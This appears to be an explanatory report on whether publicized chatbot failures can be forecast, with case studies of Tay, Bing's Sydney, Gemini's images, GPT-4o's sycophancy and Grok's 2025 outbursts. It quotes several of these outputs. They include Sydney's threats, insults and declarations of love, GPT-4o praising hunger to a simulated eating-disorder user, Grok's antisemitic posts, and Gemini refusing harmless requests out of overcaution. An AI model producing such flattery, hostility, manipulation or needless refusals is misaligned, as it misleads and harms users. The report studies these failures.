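# Can publicized misbehavior of deployed chatbots be predicted before it happens?

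## What counts as publicized misbehavior, and what counts as predicting it

A deployed chatbot is a conversational AI product that the public can use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Several have embarrassed their makers. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had baited it into posting racist messages and Microsoft had taken it down. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies. After each episode, someone says it was predictable. Whether that is true depends on whether they mean that some chatbot was likely to cause some kind of trouble, or that this particular chatbot was likely to cause this particular trouble that week.

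### The parts of a chatbot

The product is built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Before any user writes, the maker gives the model a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, explains in *System prompts* that its web and phone apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors. The company changes this prompt from time to time, but the changes do not apply to programmers who connect to Claude directly, so the same model can behave differently in two products. Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for its current models. Chats with web search switched on use other versions, which outsiders cannot read.

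Filters are automatic classifiers that AI providers run on a model's inputs and outputs to catch harmful or forbidden content in real time, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes. The platform is everything else, including the servers, the app, the search tools, and, in Grok's case, the social network where its replies appear.

A fault can start in any of these places. In February 2024 ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with gibberish. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to a fault in the software that runs the model. A language model handles words as numbers and picks each next word partly at random, according to probabilities. After an update meant to improve the service, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic produced slightly wrong numbers on some configurations of graphics chips, and the corresponding words made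 no sense together.

Grok's antisemitic posts are harder to attribute to one part of the system. NPR's reporters, in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), connected them to a weekend change in the system prompt, which added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and said the underlying language model was not at fault. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models of this kind learn at first from unfiltered online text, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce its toxic parts. These accounts are compatible, because an instruction can only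 draw out what a model is able to write. A good enough filter would have stopped the posts anyway, and Grok's official account announced a remedy that night that requires one, which was to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

Users see only the text these components produce together, under one product name, and that name goes into the headline. The distinction between the model and the product matters for prediction because no test of a model before release can catch a bad sentence that somebody adds to the system prompt a year later.

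### From a fault to a news story

Publicized misbehavior is output that established news outlets reported and that the chatbot's maker did not want or could not defend. "Could not defend" covers products that worked as built but that their makers disowned only after a public outcry.

Four things have to happen. The chatbot must have a fault, a user must trigger it, someone must notice, and a news outlet must report it. The chance of a story is then a product of four chances, each of which assumes the one before it:

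P(story) = P(fault) × P(trigger, given the fault) × P(notice, given the trigger) × P(report, given the notice)

If a fault certainly exists and each of the three later steps has an even chance, a story appears one time in eight. Measuring only whether the fault exists, however accurately, is therefore not enough to predict a story.

When ChatGPT produced gibberish in 2024, the bug was almost certain to be triggered, noticed and publicized. Any question could trigger it, and nobody could mistake the result for a normal answer. Gizmodo reported that users posted screenshots of their conversations. OpenAI opened its investigation at 6:40 p.m. New York time and had found the problem seven minutes later. A subtler bug, such as one that made ChatGPT slightly worse at Portuguese grammar, might have lasted for months without press coverage.

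Most faults never reach a public incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a harm and its entry in one. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize that AI caused it, a record has to exist and survive, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and find it within scope. The biases at these stages multiply. The paper's examples of what is most likely to get through include a chatbot in the United States whose shocking output goes viral and draws a company statement. Slow, diffuse harm to people far from English-language newsrooms is among the least likely. The public record is therefore probably better for chatbot scandals than for most harms from AI, but a longer list of scandals could still reflect more eager reporting,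 more use, or more misbehavior per use. Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of launches and changes, in which an incident could have occurred.

### One event, many reports

An incident is one event of harm or misbehavior, however many news reports describe it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on a wider definition as of July 2025, and the main public databases differ. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors, accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a stricter definition, which requires that an AI system led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards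 a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). A third collection, AIAAIC, requires a sudden event that "becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). AIAAIC's definition is the closest to publicized misbehavior, which requires publicity but not proof of harm.

The gibberish episode is a borderline case. The AI Incident Database records it as *Incident 642*, with five reports, and lists ChatGPT's users as the harmed party. But the database's current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), set a presumption against including degraded performance or ordinary inconvenience without meaningful consequences, so an editor seeing the episode for the first time today might leave it out.

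Incidents are also hard to count. The OECD's automated monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so Mengesha and colleagues warn that later articles about an old event can be recorded as a new one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) had to merge duplicate records from three databases before comparing incidents with companies' disclosures. Human reporters also split events differently. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists four Grok incidents between February and July 2025. Two were in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted and cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. NPR treated those two as one incident. A bet on "at least four Grok incidents by the end of July" would have won if they were counted separately and lost if they were combined.

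### Hard cases

If a researcher using an ordinary account gets a released chatbot to give instructions for making poison, and a newspaper reports it, that counts as publicized misbehavior. If a company gets the same instructions while testing an unreleased model and publishes the finding, that doesn't count, even if newspapers report it, because no member of the public could have triggered it. Atherton and McGregor make a similar distinction and normally exclude failures that stay inside testing. Although a laboratory finding isn't the event being forecast, it can still be excellent evidence for the forecast.

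Definitions differ on how to classify a chatbot's false answer about a voter registration deadline. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an incorrect answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue" or a product error, and becomes an incident only if a concrete harm follows. But if a journalist asks a live chatbot for the deadline and prints the false reply, it counts as publicized misbehavior even if no voter ever saw it. The journalist has triggered, noticed and reported the fault, and no maker would defend the answer. The drawback of this rule is that it includes trivial mistakes whenever an editor finds them interesting.

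Abuse that users ask for is a large category. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by cause, and attributed 198 to malicious use and only 13 to a failure of safety guardrails. Many of the malicious cases were deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures, voices or videos of real people. Such a case counts as a chatbot's misbehavior if the maker would not stand by the output, whatever the user's motive. If a swindler has a chatbot write a courteous business letter, the maker would defend the letter, so the wrongdoing is the swindler's. A chatbot that edits a stranger's photograph to make the person look undressed has misbehaved by complying with the request. The figure of 13 is likely to be low, because Li and colleagues caution that guardrail problems may be underreported, since companies have little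 reason to publish what they find in their own products.

This report does not cover cases where an autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, breaks out of a test environment. Such an agent may do more damage than any offensive post if it enters other people's systems, but no member of the public is talking to it. Its opportunities to misbehave come in test runs instead of conversations, so the history of chatbot scandals is little help in estimating how often agents escape.

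### Five kinds of prediction

On January 1, 2025, a forecaster could have made any of these claims about the coming year.

| What the claim fixes | The claim | What the forecaster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Some chatbot will misbehave publicly in 2025 | A list of past episodes |
| Product | Grok will be one of them | A comparison of makers and of how much people use their products |
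| Kind | Grok will post praise of Hitler | Knowledge of this product's weak points |
| Time | It will do so in the week of July 7 | Knowledge of changes that xAI had not yet made |
| Rate | A stated share of its replies that week will be antisemitic | Measured behavior under the new instructions, and a count of replies |

Hall told NPR that Grok's toxic output did not surprise him, and called such problems chronic in chatbots that rely on machine learning. He was right that these episodes recur. Tay, Microsoft's Bing and Gemini had all made the news before 2025, and another episode somewhere was almost certain. But that prediction was easy to make, and it didn't help companies decide what to fix or users decide what to avoid.

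It is false that the timing of Grok's July misbehavior was predictable well in advance. The instruction that apparently triggered it entered the system prompt over the July 4 weekend, so there was nothing to find in January. The odds changed once the instruction was in place. xAI had promised after the May episode to publish Grok's prompts, and Czopek's sources include an article in The Verge about the "politically incorrect" wording dated July 7, the day before the worst posts. An attentive reader of the prompt had perhaps two days to predict that Grok would misbehave that week.

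A misbehavior rate is the share of responses that show a defined kind of misbehavior, and it can be correct even if no newspaper reports the misbehavior. Rates are also difficult because they need a precise unit and a denominator, which usually only the maker knows. Mengesha and colleagues define the quantity to be estimated as the number of events of a given type in a given period, among a given group with a given exposure. Their worked example counts the conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. For 2024 they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database, with one harm each. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, evidently because a few described whole populations of users. Forecasts of "about a dozen" and "tens of thousands" for 2025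 could therefore both have been counted as correct, depending on whether the unit was entries or harms.

### Forecasts, warnings and hindcasts

A forecast is a dated statement, made before the outcome, that gives a probability or a rate for a defined event. "There is a 90 percent chance that xAI will apologize for Grok's output before the end of 2025" is a forecast if someone wrote it down in January. One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if xAI apologizes by the deadline and 0.81 if it does not, and a lower average over many forecasts is better.

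A warning is a statement that something could go wrong, with no probability and often no deadline. Hall's remark that chatbots with live access to the internet carry more risk is a warning. So, in effect, is an entry for what the OECD calls an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Warnings may do more good than forecasts, since a chatbot's maker can act on a warning without knowing the odds. But a year without incidents does not prove a warning wrong, so a record of warnings that came true is weak evidence that the people who gave them can forecast. To judge that, one would also have to collect the warnings that came to nothing.

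A hindcast tests a prediction method on past events, using only what was known before they happened. For Grok in July 2025, a fair hindcast may use the February and May episodes and the text of the new prompt, but not xAI's apology. It also may not use a reference class (the set of past cases chosen as comparable) that would occur only to someone who already knew the outcome, such as "chatbots whose makers had just told them to be politically incorrect". Hindsight in choosing the reference class is much harder to prevent, because the person choosing may not notice it.

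An expert who says afterward that the event was no surprise has made none of these predictions. The remark may be a good explanation, but it came too late for the event to prove it wrong.

### The main episodes, 2016 to 2026

- March 2016: Twitter users bait Microsoft's Tay into racist and antisemitic posts within a day of its release.
- February 2023: Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, produces threats and declarations of love in long conversations.
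- February 2024: A software bug makes ChatGPT write gibberish.
- February 2024: Google's Gemini generates historically false pictures, among them Nazi-era German soldiers of various races.
- February 2025: Users find that Grok's instructions tell it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.
- April 2025: An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users to excess, and OpenAI withdraws it.
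- May 2025: Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI blames an unauthorized change to the prompt.
- July 2025: Grok praises Hitler on X after another change to its instructions.
- Around January 2026: Grok turns photographs of real people into sexualized images at users' request.
- November 2026: Apple removes the chatbot app Talkie AI after reports of sexual messages to children, according to Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*.

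## Failures in the first days after launch: Tay, Sydney and Gemini's images

Three of these episodes followed the launch of a new product. A launch makes the timing of a failure easier to predict than it was with Grok in July 2025, because the maker knows the date in advance and many users soon encounter any fault present at launch. Still, the trouble took anywhere from hours to weeks to become public.

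| Product | Launch | Trouble becomes public | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | March 23, 2016 | Within hours | Microsoft takes it offline after about 16 hours |
| Bing's chatbot, "Sydney" | February 7, 2023 | Within a week | Microsoft caps the length of conversations after a week and a half |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Early February 2024 | About three weeks later | Google switches the feature off on February 22 |

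### Tay

Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a good-natured young American woman and put it on Twitter, where anyone could write to it and it answered in public. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and eventually it produced some of its own. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that Tay used the N-word and called feminism a "cancer". Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in its 16 hours online, or about 100 a minute, too many for anyone to check before they appeared.

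Much of the coverage treated Tay as a program that had learned racism from strangers. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft encouraged this reading by calling Tay a machine learning project and saying that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*).

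At least some of the worst tweets had a simpler cause. A user could tell Tay to repeat a message, and Tay would post it under its own name. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that people used this "repeat after me" function for hateful messages, and that Tay's offensive tweets then spread widely without their context. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in *AI #1*, a roundup of AI news from February 2023, goes further and dismisses the Tay story as almost entirely a creation of the media and Twitter. That is probably too strong, since according to eWeek, Tay moved on from parroting to offensive remarks of its own. The disagreement matters for prediction because Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse of a repeat function just by reading the list of features, but would have needed to understand how Tay learned to foresee that it would absorb racism from conversation.

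On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson, speaking to eWeek, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On Friday Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. About 40 million people had used it without comparable trouble. This was the best evidence Microsoft had the day before Tay's launch, and it must have looked very good. If every user has the same small chance of setting off a scandal, a chatbot that has had 40 million users without one should get through its first day on Twitter without one.

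XiaoIce and Tay had different kinds of users, though. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that young Chinese people exchanged messages with XiaoIce on their phones, often when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and that many told it they loved it. People who want comfort from a chatbot have little reason to feed it slurs. Tay's users on Twitter, however, had an audience they could amuse by making a company's chatbot say something appalling.

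The setting also changed what happened after a bad reply. Suppose that one XiaoIce user in a million tried to get a slur out of it. That makes 40 people, most of whom would have seen the result alone on a phone. On Twitter a single success was enough, because strangers could see it, copy it and try the trick themselves. Chinese censorship also made it less likely that an offensive or politically awkward reply would become a news story. XiaoIce's record was therefore evidence that the whole chain from fault to trigger to notice to report rarely ran to its end in China. It was poor evidence that the fault was absent, and on Twitter every later link in the chain was stronger. (How to choose comparable cases is a general statistical problem, and belongs with base rates.)

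Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, gives this explanation some support. The company launched it in December 2016 on Kik, a private messaging app. Zo made the news for telling a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was very violent, but it caused no controversy on Tay's scale. Microsoft had also learned what to filter by then, which may explain part of the difference.

On March 22, 2016, outsiders had never used Tay and could predict little beyond the general point that people on Twitter enjoy mischief. The people who had built its repeat function knew enough to predict that Tay would post slurs under its own name soon after it went live. They could not have predicted how often, because that depended on how many users joined in. It would be unfair, however, to say that this knowledge stood out.

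Microsoft's staff could see the function, but they would have noticed the danger only by asking what a bored stranger would do with it. XiaoIce had run for two years without trouble, which gave them no reason to ask.

### Sydney

Tay shaped Microsoft's later concerns. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, later described it as a catalyzing event, after which Microsoft had to solve such problems before it could rely on AI. In *What did they know, and when did they know it*, Marcus lists the lessons people drew from Tay as avoiding releasing too soon and being careful with products that learn from the open web. Bing's chatbot failed in a different way, becoming hostile to users who were merely curious and, in one case, to someone who wanted to see a film.

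On February 7, 2023, Microsoft (2023) opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers and announced that it would expand access to millions in the coming weeks. Around February 12, a user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was playing in Blackpool. As Fortune (2023) reported, Bing answered that the film was not out yet because its release date, December 16, 2022, was in the future. It gave the current date as February 12, 2023, then insisted that the year was 2022. When the user objected, it replied, "You have not been a good user."

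Other testers had worse conversations that week. The chatbot called Marvin von Hagen, who had published its confidential rules, a potential threat. It insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). On Valentine's Day, Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent two hours talking with it. He recalls in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that he had planned to ask about its capabilities. Instead, it called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that he did not love his wife. *Bing Unbound* reports that Microsoft limited users to five inputs per session a week and a half after the launch.

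Microsoft explained Bing's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first seven days. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". It gave two reasons: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users would not run into it.

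That account fits Roose's two-hour conversation, in which he asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", an idea from Jungian psychology, but not the *Avatar* exchange, which went wrong over an ordinary question about film times. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous of Microsoft to treat the failures as just a matter of tone. He also found it bizarre that Microsoft seemed to have removed the protections OpenAI had built into ChatGPT.

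A user had described the same behavior on Microsoft's own website more than two months before the launch. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, started a thread on the company's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". By Gupta's account, the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, quotes another of its replies, "I am perfect and superior." A second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and Marcus found a further complaint dated December 5. Mollman could not independently confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, but noted that they closely resembled what Roose and others later saw.

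The thread drew wide attention only on February 20, 2023, when Ben Schmidt of the mapping company Nomic posted about it. Schmidt believed that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia before its American release, and Digital Trends places those tests between November and January. Microsoft confirmed only the tests in India, saying that it had begun testing a chat feature based on earlier models there in late 2020.

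Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, first took the thread for a hoax because he could not believe that a company that advertised its responsibility had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and launched it anyway. But a post on a company's forum does not prove that the company knew. The representative who answered the complaint did not know what it was about and asked whether it concerned "a Bing issue". On February 19 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reports that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant or negligent. Parakhin's statements suggest ignorance,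 but running a public test and overlooking the complaints was itself rather negligent.

Microsoft's remark about earlier models matters because a complaint about an old model is weaker evidence about a new one. Madhyamam's 2026 article *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker, says Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India during 2022. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and the Sydney chatbot that Roose talked to ran on an early version of it. Microsoft first denied the test and later confirmed it. Gupta may or may not have been talking to GPT-4, but Microsoft had real users' conversations with that model before the launch.

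The New Yorker also reported that the test in India bypassed a joint safety board. Microsoft has said that it and OpenAI set up this board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that GPT-4 went through such a review. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the test. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach was "just kind of completely ignored", in a passage that Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI #16*.

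OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a more direct warning early in 2023, urging it to slow down. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarizes a Wall Street Journal article about the warning from later that year. The Journal's sources said that the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. This is the best evidence that somebody foresaw the trouble, since the warning was about the right product and roughly the right kind of failure, and it went to people who could have delayed the launch. However, the sources were anonymous and spoke after the event, when OpenAI's side had good reason to remember having been cautious.

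Microsoft's executives said that only real use could have exposed the problem. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal, and that the bad cases were a handful among a million testers. Scott's claim is reasonable if the problem was that rare. If ten people in a million encountered it, a laboratory test with 1,000 ordinary users would have had only about a 1 percent chance of including one of them.

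But the numbers are doubtful. Mehdi could count only reported cases, and NPR found that many testers, including its own staff, had had strange experiences. A laboratory also doesn't have to wait for ordinary users to find problems. Microsoft distinguishes systematic measurement from red-team testing, in which experts look for a system's weaknesses. An expert who argued with the chatbot for an afternoon could well have found the same behavior that Gupta found by comparing it to a robot.

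Microsoft should also have expected people to have long, personal conversations with Sydney. By December 2016 its chatbot Zo had held one conversation of 1,229 turns, which lasted 9 hours and 53 minutes, and XiaoIce's users had been confiding in it for years. XiaoIce's conversations were a good guide to how people would talk to Sydney, though they had not helped much in predicting how Twitter users would treat Tay.

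On February 6, 2023, an outsider could safely have predicted that some chatbot would soon cause embarrassment. Meta had recently withdrawn one that invented a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Someone at Microsoft who knew about Gupta's thread, OpenAI's advice and the launch date could have predicted much more specifically that, within days of reaching a large audience, Bing's chatbot would insult users who contradicted it. If Microsoft had kept the conversations from India and counted the hostile ones, it could even have estimated how often this would happen. Nothing suggests that any one person had combined this information.

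If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI's advice stood out at the time, whereas Gupta's thread looked to outsiders like one angry post on a support forum. Schmidt drew attention to it only after the headlines had made it clear what to look for. Microsoft had less excuse for overlooking the thread, because it could have searched its own forum for the code name.

### Gemini's images

Google's trouble a year later took longer to surface. In early February 2024, the company added an image generator to Gemini that could create pictures of people, and about three weeks later its pictures spread across social media. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday, February 22, according to Fox Business'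 *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

Image generators learn from existing pictures, in which some groups appear far more often than others in particular roles, so without further tuning a generator may draw every doctor as a white man. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google Search, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity.

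According to Raghavan, two things then went wrong. The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious "over time" than Google had intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan did not make clear whether this change happened during development or after the launch. If it happened after the launch, no test before release could have caught the refusals, but testing could still have caught the images of soldiers, which came from the first problem.

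People who test a correction for one error can easily miss the opposite error. For example, if Google's testers had used requests designed to catch the old bias and scored each batch of pictures by how varied the people were, a batch with too much variety would have scored well.

| Request | What the user should get | Gemini after the correction | Effect on a variety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football players | A range of people | A range of people | Rises, correctly |
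| German soldiers of the Nazi era | Historically accurate people | A range of people | Rises, wrongly |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | A white veterinarian | Possibly a refusal | None, if the testers leave out such requests |

The test set would probably not include the request for soldiers, since the old bias did no harm there. If the testers added it, the inaccurate picture would still count as a success under the same scoring rule, so they would also need a different standard of correctness for historical requests.

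Let *s* be the strength of the correction, *U*(*s*) the share of bad results on open requests, such as those for football players, and *H*(*s*) the share on historical ones. As *s* grows, *U* falls and *H* rises. Testers who measure only *U* will always prefer a stronger correction, even though this raises *H*. They can find a sensible setting only if they measure both.

Google's tests may have had this flaw, but that is a guess, because Raghavan did not describe them. In a memo to staff, which NPR reviewed for a report carried by Michigan Public, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming". These promises make the guess plausible, because he probably would not have made them if the existing processes and tests had worked.

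Before the launch, only people at Google knew how the company had tuned the image generator. They could have predicted the kind of failure from the design, without a user's complaint or a partner's warning. Anyone who knew that Gemini was supposed to vary the people in its pictures could ask when variety would be wrong, and historical scenes are among the first answers that come to mind. Together with the launch date, this was enough to predict which product would fail, how it would fail, and that it would happen within weeks. Predicting how often it would fail would also have required a count of how many users ask for historical scenes. Once the feature was live, outsiders could request a picture and see the fault themselves. They had up to three weeks to find it, and an attentive user could have predicted the news story from a single picture.

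The question about history seems obvious now, but hindsight may exaggerate how obvious it was in January 2024. Google was focused on failures it had already seen in image generators. Raghavan listed those the company had tried to avoid, including violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He closed by saying he could not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive. That was a very safe prediction, and it would not have helped anyone at Google find the images of soldiers before the public did.

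## Failures after a change to a running chatbot: ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's outbursts

ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022 and Grok since November 2023, and by the spring of 2025 both had plenty of users looking for faults. Their failures that year came within hours or days of a change to the running product.

### Why a chatbot can fail overnight

A chatbot's model does not normally learn from its users as it talks to them. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which stay fixed after training until the maker installs a new version. If the weights, the system prompt and the surrounding software stay the same, the same questions will get the same mix of answers months later. Users may still find a new trick, but when ordinary conversations suddenly go wrong, something has usually changed.

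Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to a running chatbot by where they happen. A maker can alter the model's weights by training it further, or compress them to save money. Without changing the model, it can edit the system prompt, the filters, the search tools or the rules for which model answers which request. It can also switch models mid-conversation. Users may not notice these changes, because the product keeps its name.

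Launch risk is the chance that a new product contains a fault that the public will find, and change risk is the chance that a later change to the product adds one. Each week of heavy use without an incident lowers launch risk, because somebody would probably have found an existing fault by now. A year without incidents is much weaker evidence about next month's version, because nobody has used that version yet and the maker may have been lucky rather than careful.

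### ChatGPT's flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Some of its replies were merely silly, but others encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

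OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it released the update anyway. The programmer Simon Willison found the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

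OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

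A modest change in the scoring can reverse what a model learns, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can either criticize it honestly or praise it.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattery | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

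In this example, training favors honesty until the thumbs signal makes up about 43 percent of the total, and flattery above that point. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights of its training signals, and several changes acted at once, but the example shows why changes that look harmless individually can do damage together. OpenAI had tested many adjustments separately and found each beneficial. An update that combines ten adjustments contains 45 pairs that might interact badly.

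OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. It also had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release.

OpenAI then gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test, a live comparison between two versions of a product. These users seemed to like the new version. This result was less reassuring than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so the test was partly a check that the training had worked. The other measures, such as which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the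 product, were also poor at distinguishing a helpful chatbot from a flattering one.

The only bad sign came from OpenAI's "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The update had good metrics, and OpenAI chose to launch it despite the concerns of a few testers.

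None of the launch tests measured flattery, although it was a familiar problem. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with simulated users who described themselves before asking a political question, and found that larger models tended to give the answer such a user would prefer. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that chatbots often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not part of the launch process.

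OpenAI seems to have missed the flattery mostly for organizational reasons. It had a formal process for blocking a model that might help someone build a weapon, but a looser one for a model with an unpleasant personality. It also admits that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A test modeled on Sharma's work might still have missed the flattery, since a chatbot can stick to its facts and still praise a terrible plan. But comparing how the old and new versions responded to a few hundred bad plans would have taken little work, and I expect it would have shown a difference.

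Neither post-mortem includes how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that caused no trouble, so their unease may seem more predictive in hindsight than it was.

Outsiders had even less information. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the release notes gave few details. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the fault became obvious within a weekend. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

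Afterward OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also said it would let volunteers try some updates early, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations. The promise to announce updates may matter most for forecasting, because outsiders cannot assess the risk of an update they don't know about.

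### Grok and "white genocide"

Grok's failures in 2025 involved its instructions. In February, users found a line in them that protected Musk and Trump from criticism. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the employee had made the change without approval. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

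The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For a few hours that day, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got a reply on the subject. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, discussed the prompt with 404 Media but also raised further training as a possible cause, though the two can look the same from outside.

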